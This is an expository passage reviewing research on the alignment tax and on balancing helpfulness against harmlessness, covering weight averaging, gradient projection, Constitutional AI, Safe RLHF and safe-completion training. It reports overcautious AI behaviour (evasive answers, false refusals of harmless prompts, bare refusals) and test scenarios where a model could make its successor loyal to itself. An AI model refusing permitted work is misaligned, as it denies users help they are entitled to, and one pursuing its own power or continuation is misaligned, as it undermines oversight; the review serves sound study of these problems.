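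Moving the weights only part of the way to their trained values should reduce the damage to old skills more than it reduces the reward gain. If the old skills are at their best at the starting weights, the damage grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, while the reward grows roughly in proportion to the distance. The same reasoning underlies the square-root relation between reward and KL divergence. Moving half the way would therefore keep half of the gain and cause only a quarter of the damage. But this applies to any method that keeps the weights close to their starting values, so it doesn't explain why averaging should do better than the other methods.

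Lin and colleagues explain the advantage in terms of features, the patterns in the input that a network uses. Suppose two models use n features each, of which n_o are the same, and each feature fails with probability p. If the models do similar tasks, the averaged model can draw on both sets of features, and different features are less likely to fail together. For unrelated tasks, one model's features are no help with the other's task. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that the benefit of averaging is greater for similar tasks than for unrelated ones by

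F(√2 · (1 − p) · n / √(n + n_o)) − F((1 − p) · √n),

where F rises as the number in its brackets rises. With 20 features per model and a failure rate of 10%, the second number is 4.0. The first is 5.7 if the models share no features, 4.6 if they share ten and 4.0 if they share all of them. Averaging therefore helps most when two models do similar work in different ways.

This theory is about simple classifiers, but it implies that averaging should help language models most in their early layers, which process words in ways that almost any task needs. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time, leaving the others as they were after preference training. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, and did so after DPO and PPO too. This supports the theory, but preference training may simply have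 damaged the early layers, in which case restoring them would help even if the two sets of features didn't complement each other.

This result led the researchers to use a different α for each of three groups of layers. They fixed the average of the three values, then chose the combination that gave the highest probability to answers written by the preference-trained model. This improved the trade-off further. Using six or nine groups worked slightly less well, apparently because the extra flexibility raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension.

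They then applied layer-wise averaging to Zephyr-7B-β, a public model that other developers had made from Mistral-7B with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its common-sense score from 66.3 to 66.6. On AlpacaEval, its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, but this difference is about ten of the 805 prompts and could be chance.

Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2. In their formula, α is the weight on the preference-trained model, so a value of 0.2 would keep only a fifth of what the training changed. That would be unlikely to produce a better assistant than keeping the whole change, unless the full training had gone too far. A developer would do better to test several values, which requires no further training.

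### Removing the part of a step that conflicts

Averaging repairs the damage afterwards. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to prevent it at each training step. (They are a different team from the one behind SAVeR², though the two methods are related.)

The method works on gradients. The gradient of a loss has one number for each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. For a small step, the change in any loss is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the step.

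Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of its loss on general tasks is (1, 0), the gradient of its safety loss is (−0.6, 0.8), and the step size is 0.1. An ordinary safety step changes the parameters by −0.1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.06, −0.08). The safety loss falls by 0.10, but the general loss rises by 0.06, and this rise is an alignment tax.

Sun and colleagues remove the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general gradient, which leaves (0, 0.8) and makes the step (0, −0.08). To first order, the general loss doesn't change, but the safety loss falls by only 0.064. Raising the step size from 0.1 to about 0.16 would restore the full safety gain if the gradients stayed constant over the step.

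Now suppose the safety gradient is (0.6, 0.8).

| Safety gradient | Step | Change in general loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.8) | Ordinary | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | Projected | 0 | −0.064 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Ordinary | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Projected | 0 | −0.064 |

With the sign flipped, the ordinary step lowers both losses, which is an alignment bonus. Projection removes the shared component whatever its sign, so the model loses this bonus. SAVeR² corrects only when the two updates conflict, so it would have kept the bonus.

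A real model has billions of parameters and many abilities worth protecting. Sun and colleagues calculate one general gradient from up to 200 examples of helpful answers and another from up to 200 examples about truthfulness. They remove the directions of both gradients from every safety update, and recalculate them every five steps for DPO and every 30 for supervised fine-tuning.

They tested this on two assistant models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,000 examples of safety training. The table gives Qwen's results after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

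| Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| With weight averaging | 73.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 | 60.4 |
| With LoRA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 29.4 |
| With 10,000 general examples | 73.2 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 56.9 |
| With projection | 97.1 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |

Projection recovered almost all of the IFEval loss without making the model less safe, although MMLU fell a little further than with ordinary training. Weight averaging also protected IFEval but lost 22 points on StrongReject, a worse trade-off than Lin's results suggest. LoRA damaged IFEval the most, even though it changes far fewer parameters than full training. The number of trainable parameters is evidently a poor guide to how much a model will forget.

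Projection worked less well on Llama. It recovered 14 of the 24 points lost on IFEval, but the StrongReject score fell by five points compared with ordinary safety training. Safety on WildChat, another set of requests, fell by 14 points.

Sun and colleagues summarise Qwen's results as an average gain of 42.7% with projection, compared with 34.0% without it. This average weights each score's percentage change equally, so a very low score can have a large effect on it. SimpleQA, which rose from 0.5 to 3.0, accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points between the two averages. The IFEval result is better evidence that the method works.

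Projection mainly protects the abilities that the developer's examples cover. In the DPO experiments on Qwen, using only the helpfulness examples left the SimpleQA score at 1.9. Using only the truthfulness examples raised it to 3.2 but lowered the IFEval score by about 1.5 points compared with ordinary DPO. Using both sets gave 3.4 on SimpleQA and preserved the IFEval score.

The two-parameter example also doesn't explain why projection raised StrongReject from 63.6 to 72.6 in Qwen's DPO run, even though projection should reduce the safety gain from each step. The method may do more than keep two gradients apart, or the change in direction may help the safety training generalise.

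### When a harmless first step leads to damage

The calculation above holds only for small steps, because gradients change as the parameters do. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that these changes can defeat first-order protection. They study the reverse problem, in which harmless fine-tuning makes a model less safe, but the same geometry could apply to other skills.

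Their argument requires three conditions. The old skill must depend strongly on a small number of directions in parameter space. The new training must at first move the parameters at right angles to those directions. The curvature of its loss must then turn the gradient towards them as training continues.

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, both starting at 0. The loss on the old skill is 50x², which depends only on x. The loss on the new task is −y − ½xy. Its gradient at the start is (0, −1), so training at first raises y and leaves x unchanged. But the gradient's first component is −½y, so once y has grown, training raises x too.

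If the steps are very small, then after a training time of t, y is about t and x is about t²/4. At t = 0.2, x is 0.01 and the old skill's loss is 0.005. At t = 0.4, x is 0.04 and the loss is 0.08, so doubling the training time multiplied the loss by 16.

Springer and colleagues prove that this happens generally when their conditions hold. Early in training, the drift grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time, and the damage grows at least in proportion to t⁴. This could explain why a model's refusals sometimes hold up for a while and then seem to collapse.

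However, the proof applies only to ordinary gradient descent. In the example, a method that deleted the x-component of every step would stop the drift. Projection onto fixed directions fails only if the sensitive directions change during training. Springer and colleagues accept that a continually updated projection could avoid the problem.

Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that the directions do change. When they calculated the general gradients only once, the SimpleQA score ended at 1.5, about the same as with no protection. It reached 2.9 when they updated the gradients every ten steps and 3.4 when they updated them every five. More frequent updating isn't always better, though, because the IFEval score was lower with updates every two steps than every five.

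Direct evidence for the curvature argument is limited. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on seven datasets and measured how far the weight changes extended into safety-sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA, this measure mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm. They lacked the resources to measure the curvature that is supposed to cause the drift. Their proof also assumes that the model starts perfectly optimised for the skill in question.

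It is unclear how much of this argument applies to the alignment tax, the loss of general ability during safety training. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 3% of a model's weights destroyed its refusals but left its other capabilities intact. If refusals depend on a few sensitive directions and general ability is spread more widely, the argument describes a weakness of safety training better than the alignment tax.

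### Rewards that suit the question

Some benchmark scores probably fall because of the kind of answer that training rewards, such as a full sentence in reply to a DROP question. If so, the model hasn't lost any ability, and preserving its old weights addresses the problem only indirectly.

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested a reward that treats open-ended and factual questions differently. They trained models based on LLaMA-2-7B with PPO, but replaced the usual reward model with a formula. For open-ended questions,

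reward = (number of words / 100) × share of three-word sequences that are unique × relevance to the question.

For questions with a definite answer, such as how many films are in the *Fast and Furious* series, the reward depends on how closely the answer resembles a reference answer. It still includes a penalty for repetition, but no bonus for length. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types, and the researchers agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.

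Rewarding length alone failed, as a strong reward model's scores for the answers rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell. Kim and Seo report that using separate rewards made the qualities people prefer more common while keeping the alignment tax on other language tasks small. Their method needs a reference answer for every factual question, which is a real burden, but developers already have such answers for much of the data they use to train on checkable tasks.

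### Starting alignment during pretraining

If late training damages skills a model has already learned, it might help to teach good behaviour while the model is still learning everything else. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Alignment Pretraining*, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and act well.

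The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. On questions for which the researchers had generated matching documents, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained on good examples 9% of the time. On questions without matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates on the matched questions were 34% and 9%.

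The table shows general ability scores, in percent, after all this training. The average also includes two tests not listed separately. GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and PIQA covers everyday physical reasoning.

| When the good examples appeared | MMLU | ARC, easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 49 |
| Throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 45 |
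| Last tenth of pretraining only | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 47 |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. The average fell by only two to four points, but scores fell by 11 points on ARC and PIQA when the documents appeared throughout training, and by six points on MMLU when they appeared only late. Each full run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which limited the researchers to one run of each kind, so they couldn't tell how much scores vary by chance. They also note that the ordinary training text had been selected partly for good scores on several of these benchmarks, so adding almost anything else might lower those scores.

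Inserting the documents late requires much less training. The short extra stage used a billion tokens, half of them synthetic, and could be applied to an existing base model. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model given this extra stage chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on the documents throughout.

These experiments show how much performance a model loses when a developer adds alignment pretraining to the usual later training. They don't show whether the developer could then use less of that later training, which is the most likely way for alignment pretraining to reduce the alignment tax. The scenarios also concern deception, power-seeking and shutdown, so the scores are weak evidence about helpfulness or about refusing dangerous requests.

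### Costs, sizes and the question of scale

| Remedy | Extra cost | Largest model tested | Main thing left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-ptx | Original training text, eight passages per answer | 175 billion | Why DROP and SQuAD still declined in a longer run |
| Weight averaging | A saved copy of the old weights and some testing | About 7 billion | Why it cost so much safety in Sun's comparison |
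| Gradient projection | About 60% more training time | 8 billion | Why it sometimes improved safety |
| Separate rewards | Reference answers and sorted questions | About 7 billion | How much of the tax is answering style |
| Alignment pretraining | At least half a billion tokens of synthetic text | 6.9 billion | Which losses are due to chance |

Weight averaging is the obvious remedy to try first, because it needs almost no extra compute and is easy to undo. Developers should check safety as well as the benchmarks afterwards. Those who still have the original training text can use PPO-ptx, the only one of these methods with results on a very large model. Projection needs more compute than weight averaging but less than PPO-ptx. In Sun and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning runs, ordinary training took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general examples 4 hours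 5 minutes.

None of this work explains why large models would lose less than small ones, as Anthropic's did. It isn't clear that they always do, since InstructGPT's largest model lost the most. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After DPO without projection, IFEval scores fell by 6.5, 2.2 and 1.1 points, so the loss shrank with size. After supervised fine-tuning, they fell by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, with no such trend. The smallest model also gained about twice as much as the others on StrongReject under DPO, so it may have lost more because the training changed it more.

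The number of parameters alone can't explain why larger models keep more of their old skills, even though a larger network has more room for updates that leave those skills alone. Springer and colleagues calculate that if updates to a model with n parameters pointed in random directions, an average share of d/n of their squared length would fall within any d sensitive directions. This overlap would shrink as the model grew, but for 100 sensitive directions it is already less than one part in 100,000 in a model with 13 million parameters, the smallest that Anthropic trained. So small an overlap should do almost no noticeable damage. Anthropic's small models still lost a great deal of skill, so their updates must have overlapped with old skills far more than chance would predict.

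Large models may instead need smaller changes to learn the same behaviour, or may store their skills in parts of the network that preference training disturbs less. Researchers could test these explanations by training models of several sizes to the same gain in reward, then measuring how far the weights moved and how strongly the reward's gradient conflicted with the gradients for older skills.

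## Training methods that balance helpfulness and harmlessness

Methods that protect a model's old skills don't determine how cautious it is with sensitive requests. Anthropic's early policies were far too cautious, recommending therapy at the least sign of displeasure. Bai and colleagues came to believe that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Refusing well only requires recognising harmful requests, whereas every ordinary request needs its own answer. Even the project's final assistant was sometimes evasive. When the researchers asked it who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it had no criteria for determining that.

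More red-teaming data of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because if refusing is the least harmful thing a model can do, a policy quickly learns to refuse and then has nothing better to learn. Bai and colleagues would have preferred what they call a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it, but their red-teaming data contained few examples of this.

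The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and proposed having crowdworkers choose the best answer to a harmful request in future. This kind of choice can be difficult. In early trials, workers who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour were sometimes confused when asked to pick the less harmful reply, and labelled pairs the wrong way round.

These two fixes differ in what they can achieve. Suppose a training method can produce one assistant that answers 95% of ordinary requests well and handles 80% of harmful ones safely, and another that scores 85% and 95%, but none that beats either of them on both measures. Both assistants lie on the method's Pareto front. Changing the share of helpfulness prompts moves a developer from one to the other. Better examples of how to handle a harmful request might shift the front itself, for instance by producing an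 assistant that scores 95% on both measures.

### Labels from a model with written principles

In a second Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to get those better examples without asking crowdworkers for them. They kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced all the human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgements, guided by 16 short written principles.

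In the first stage, a model trained only for helpfulness answers a red-teaming prompt, criticises its own answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. It then criticises this answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrites it to advise against the idea and mention the legal risk. The team ran four such rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing a principle at random each time. The critiques were often inaccurate, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. The researchers then trained a base model to imitate all the revisions, along with the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests.

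In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them according to a principle. If the feedback model gives answer A a 70% probability of being better, the preference model learns to predict 70%. These soft labels worked much better than recording only the winner. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

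They trained a single preference model on these labels and about 135,000 human helpfulness comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning as before. One score therefore still combines helpfulness and harmlessness, as in the experiments on mixed preference models, but the harmlessness comparisons can now favour a response that explains its objection over one that refuses without explanation.

Crowdworkers compared 24 versions of the models in about 10,000 helpfulness tests and 8,000 harmlessness tests. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than those trained on human harmlessness labels, and they were virtually never evasive. The team measured the large models at many points in training, which gives a curve of harmlessness against helpfulness for each method. Comparing these curves gives better evidence of an improved trade-off than comparing two finished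 assistants would.

However, the test favoured the constitutional models. The researchers told crowdworkers that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection. The rival model was trained on earlier human labels, from workers who had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion, so it was judged by a different standard from the one it was trained on. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues attribute to growing evasiveness. The researchers also scored 256 of its answers to each of 64 red-teaming prompts on a separate harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, and by that measure it became steadily less harmful.

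The front probably did shift, but the experiment can't show whether AI labels caused the shift. People told to prefer explained refusals might have produced equally good labels. The two kinds of model also differed before reinforcement learning, since the constitutional ones had already learned to imitate the revisions.

The old failure also returned in a new form when the models were trained for too long. They could become overly harsh, or add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to red-teaming prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the team judged this only by reading samples. Editing a principle and generating new labels is much cheaper than collecting tens of thousands of new human judgements.

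### Two preference models and a switch

Meta kept human labels for its chat models but trained two preference models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a single preference model has to learn both which answer is better and how to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones, so training two makes the task easier. The table gives the two models' accuracy, in percent, on Meta's own comparisons and on Anthropic's.

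| Preference model | Meta, helpfulness | Meta, safety | Anthropic, helpful | Anthropic, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| Safety | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 74.7 |

Meta's helpfulness and safety models each trained on some of both kinds of data, so neither scores below 50% on the other's data, whereas Anthropic's models trained on a single kind did. About a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness, which was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe. The helpfulness model also saw some safety comparisons, and it scored less than two points below the safety model on Meta's safety pairs. The gap was 4.4 points on pairs where raters had found one answer significantly better.

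During reinforcement learning, a simple rule picks which score to use:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15;
reward = helpfulness score, otherwise.

Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9. The reward is 0.9 if the answer's safety score is 0.20, but falls to 0.10 if the safety score is 0.10. Meta then rescales the reward before subtracting the KL penalty. Meta's rule explicitly does the sorting that Bai and colleagues thought large preference models might learn, using a tag that a developer can inspect and correct.

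The rule misses many unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt can therefore easily pass as safe and earn a high reward for being helpful. For tagged prompts, the rule ignores the helpfulness score, so the policy learns to be useful there only if the safety raters valued usefulness. Usefulness was part of Meta's guidelines, under which a good answer was supposed to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and then give further information if possible.

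Meta tested the effect of safety data by fine-tuning six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially and the average helpfulness score stayed constant.

But the models also refused legitimate requests more often as the safety data increased. With all the safety data, false refusals were still rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they sound alarming, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. An average over ordinary prompts will therefore hardly reflect false refusals that occur mostly on unusual requests.

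Meta also used context distillation to teach the model to answer as if it had been told to be safe and responsible. Doing this with ordinary prompts made answers worse and caused more false refusals. Even with adversarial prompts, it could make a good answer vague, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety model scored it higher than the original.

None of these experiments compares a policy trained with two preference models against one trained with a single combined model. Using two models may shift the front, because each has a simpler task to learn, but Meta's results mainly show that plenty of helpfulness data limits the damage from adding safety data. The 0.15 threshold only sets the position on that front. Raising it would catch more unsafe answers but also override the helpfulness score for more harmless ones.

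### A limit on harm

A developer could instead set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, took this approach. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness, and nobody has to decide which matters more.

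The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. They also trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels, so that the sign of its score shows whether it classes an answer as harmful (positive) or harmless (negative).

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

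maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ 0,

where J_R is the average reward of the policy's answers and J_C is their average cost plus a constant d. A larger d makes the limit stricter. To turn this into something a policy can be trained on, they use a Lagrangian, which adds the limit to the objective as a penalty:

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R + λ · J_C].

The multiplier λ sets how much helpfulness is needed to offset one unit of harm. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and updating λ. The multiplier rises while the average harm cost is over the limit and falls once the cost is safely under it.

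*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images and trains in a similar way, gives the update as

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · J_C,

where α sets the speed. Take λ = 1 and α = 0.1, and suppose the policy's answers are too harmful, with J_C = 2. Then ln λ goes from 0 to 0.2, and λ becomes 1.22. Now suppose that, for some prompt, a full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At the old price, both are worth 2 (3 − 1 and 1 + 1). At the new price, the full answer is worth 1.78 and the refusal 2.22, so training now favours the refusal. If J_C had been −2, λ would have fallen to 0.82 and training would have favoured the full answer.

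Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small assistant model, collecting new comparisons in each round and adding new red-teaming prompts from the second round on. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Elo scores based on human judgements rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means that people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

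Alpaca had never had preference training, though, so almost any competent method would have improved both its helpfulness and its harmlessness. A more informative comparison is with other policies the researchers trained on reward − ν · cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The extreme values improved one goal at the expense of the other. The middle values, 1 and 2, did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the results.

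In theory, adjusting the penalty weight during training should not shift the front. Once λ settles, the policy is maximising reward minus λ times cost, which is the fixed-weight objective with ν equal to that λ, so some fixed weight would do equally well at the theoretical optimum. Dai and colleagues may have missed that weight between their seven values, or changing the weight during a run may help a real network learn. Either way, the multiplier's main benefit is finding a policy that meets the cost limit without a search over many training runs.

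The separate labels are a better candidate for shifting the front. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time when judging helpfulness alone and 66.5% when judging safety alone, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Ordinary RLHF, trained on overall preferences between the same first-round answers, improved helpfulness notably but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The two approaches differed in both labels and training method, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each.

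A limit on average cost also allows harmful individual answers. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 9, the average is zero, so a policy could offset an occasional very harmful answer by being unnecessarily cautious elsewhere. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this relaxation and also notes that Safe RLHF needs a lot of memory and computing because it trains three models.

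Later work has changed the form of the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several other successors, including HC-RLHF, which requires the policy to meet the limit with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than only the average, as Safe RLHF does. The 2026 paper's method, LARA, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is writing an answer. In principle, this makes the balance much easier to change, because the model doesn't have to be trained again.

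### Rewarding the safest useful answer

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) instead split a written safety policy into separate clauses and use them to give the model fine-grained feedback on how it handles a request. This gives the developer more control over what a refusal looks like than one overall preference score does. But the model can still refuse the wrong requests, even if its refusals are graded precisely.

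OpenAI's newer method is designed to avoid a choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same calculations about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. One is worded like a technical exercise, and the other begins "Tell me how to light". OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 had been trained to respond according to the user's apparent intention. GPT-5, trained with the new method, declined to give the details even for the technical wording, but it pointed to the relevant fire-safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

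The training begins with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of reply, which are a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores how well the answer complies with the written safety policy and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

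r = h · s.

A severe violation has s = 0 and therefore earns nothing, however useful it is. The helpfulness score h can be high in two ways. An answer can do what the user asked, or it can serve the user's underlying needs through a well-explained refusal and constructive alternatives. These invented scores for a borderline request show the effect:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
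|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A bare refusal, which scored well under Anthropic's 2022 preference model, now scores no better than dangerous instructions, so the reward encourages the policy to learn a more useful response. As the last row shows, a high helpfulness score can still offset a mild violation when the scores are multiplied, which makes the reward less strict than a true limit. How often this matters depends on how sharply the safety model lowers the scores of borderline answers.

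Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of refusal training and safe-completion training, using two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. People who were not shown OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. In the table, safety is the share of a model's answers that they rated safe or borderline safe, and helpfulness is how often they rated its answer strictly more helpful than the other model's.

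| Comparison | Model | Safety | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled | Safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Released models | o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Released models | GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The safe-completion model was clearly more helpful and at least as safe. Reviewers gave a third fewer of its answers the lowest safety rating. Automatic grading gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts covering illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate speech and private data. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the rest. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious.

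The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

The automatic helpfulness scores need to be read with some care. The largest gain in the controlled comparison, more than one point out of four, was on malicious prompts. But on the grading scale, a flat refusal scores 1, safety education 2, and concrete alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or two just by adding advice to its refusals, whether or not the person wanted it. The scores also cover only safe answers, so the two models were scored on somewhat different sets of prompts.

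OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, models refused requests that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate. If the refusal-trained model learned the older, stricter rules, they account for part of its disadvantage. The looser policy sets a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and OpenAI could have combined it with almost any training method.

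Even so, the controlled run is the best evidence among these methods for a real shift. Very little differed between the two models, and people who didn't know OpenAI's rules found one of them more helpful without finding it less safe. The run doesn't show how much a simpler change would have achieved, because the other model's refusals were mostly bare. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a simpler change, steering refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. Adding a model of that kind to OpenAI's comparison would help separate the benefit of politer refusals from the benefit of partial answers.

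### A filter in front of the assistant

A developer could also take refusals out of the preference model altogether, and block harmful requests before they reach the assistant. For such a filter, Bai and colleagues proposed their measure of how far a prompt's activations lie from those of helpfulness prompts, which needs no harmful examples. If x is the new prompt's list of activations, μ the average list for helpfulness prompts, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and which ones vary together, the standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

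distance = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

With a single activation, this distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. The team's version subtracts the distance computed as if the activations varied independently, so the result measures how unusual their combination is. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. A prompt that raises both by 1 gets 1.1 − 2 = −0.9. One that raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1 gets 10 − 2 = 8, although neither activation is unusual on its own.

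The largest model's AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, was about 0.85, or 0.94 with ten harmful examples. If the scores for both kinds of prompt followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught 90% of harmful requests would still block about 18% of ordinary ones. At 0.85, it would block about 43%. If one request in a hundred is harmful, even the better filter would block around 20 ordinary requests for every harmful one it caught.

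The filter also detects unusual requests, whether or not they are harmful. This can be useful to someone who wants a coding assistant to respond only to requests about code. But Chehbouni and colleagues later found that Anthropic's helpful and red-teaming prompts differ in subject and vocabulary, so some of the filter's success may come from detecting slurs and mentions of drugs. The filter could miss a polite request for something dangerous, and an assistant trained only to be helpful would then answer it. Anthropic's helpful-only models were far easier to red-team than those trained to be both helpful and harmless.

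Moving the filter's threshold only trades blocking harmless requests against letting harmful ones through. To reduce one error without increasing the other, a developer needs a better detector, or a better way to use its score than refusing outright. For example, flagged requests could go to a more cautious assistant, so that a user whose request was flagged by mistake would get a less detailed answer instead of a refusal.

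## Human ratings and the refusal rates of released models

Preference models and automatic graders only predict what people will think of an assistant, so the 2022 studies also used direct human ratings. In Anthropic's tests, a crowdworker chatted with two models at once and chose between their two replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted these choices, collected for many pairs of models, into Elo ratings.

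### How Elo ratings work

If model A has the rating E_A and model B the rating E_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

Two models with equal Elo ratings are each expected to win 50% of comparisons. A model that leads by 100 points is expected to win 64%, by 200 points 76%, and by 400 points 91%. The preference model uses the same curve in different units, with one point of preference score equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

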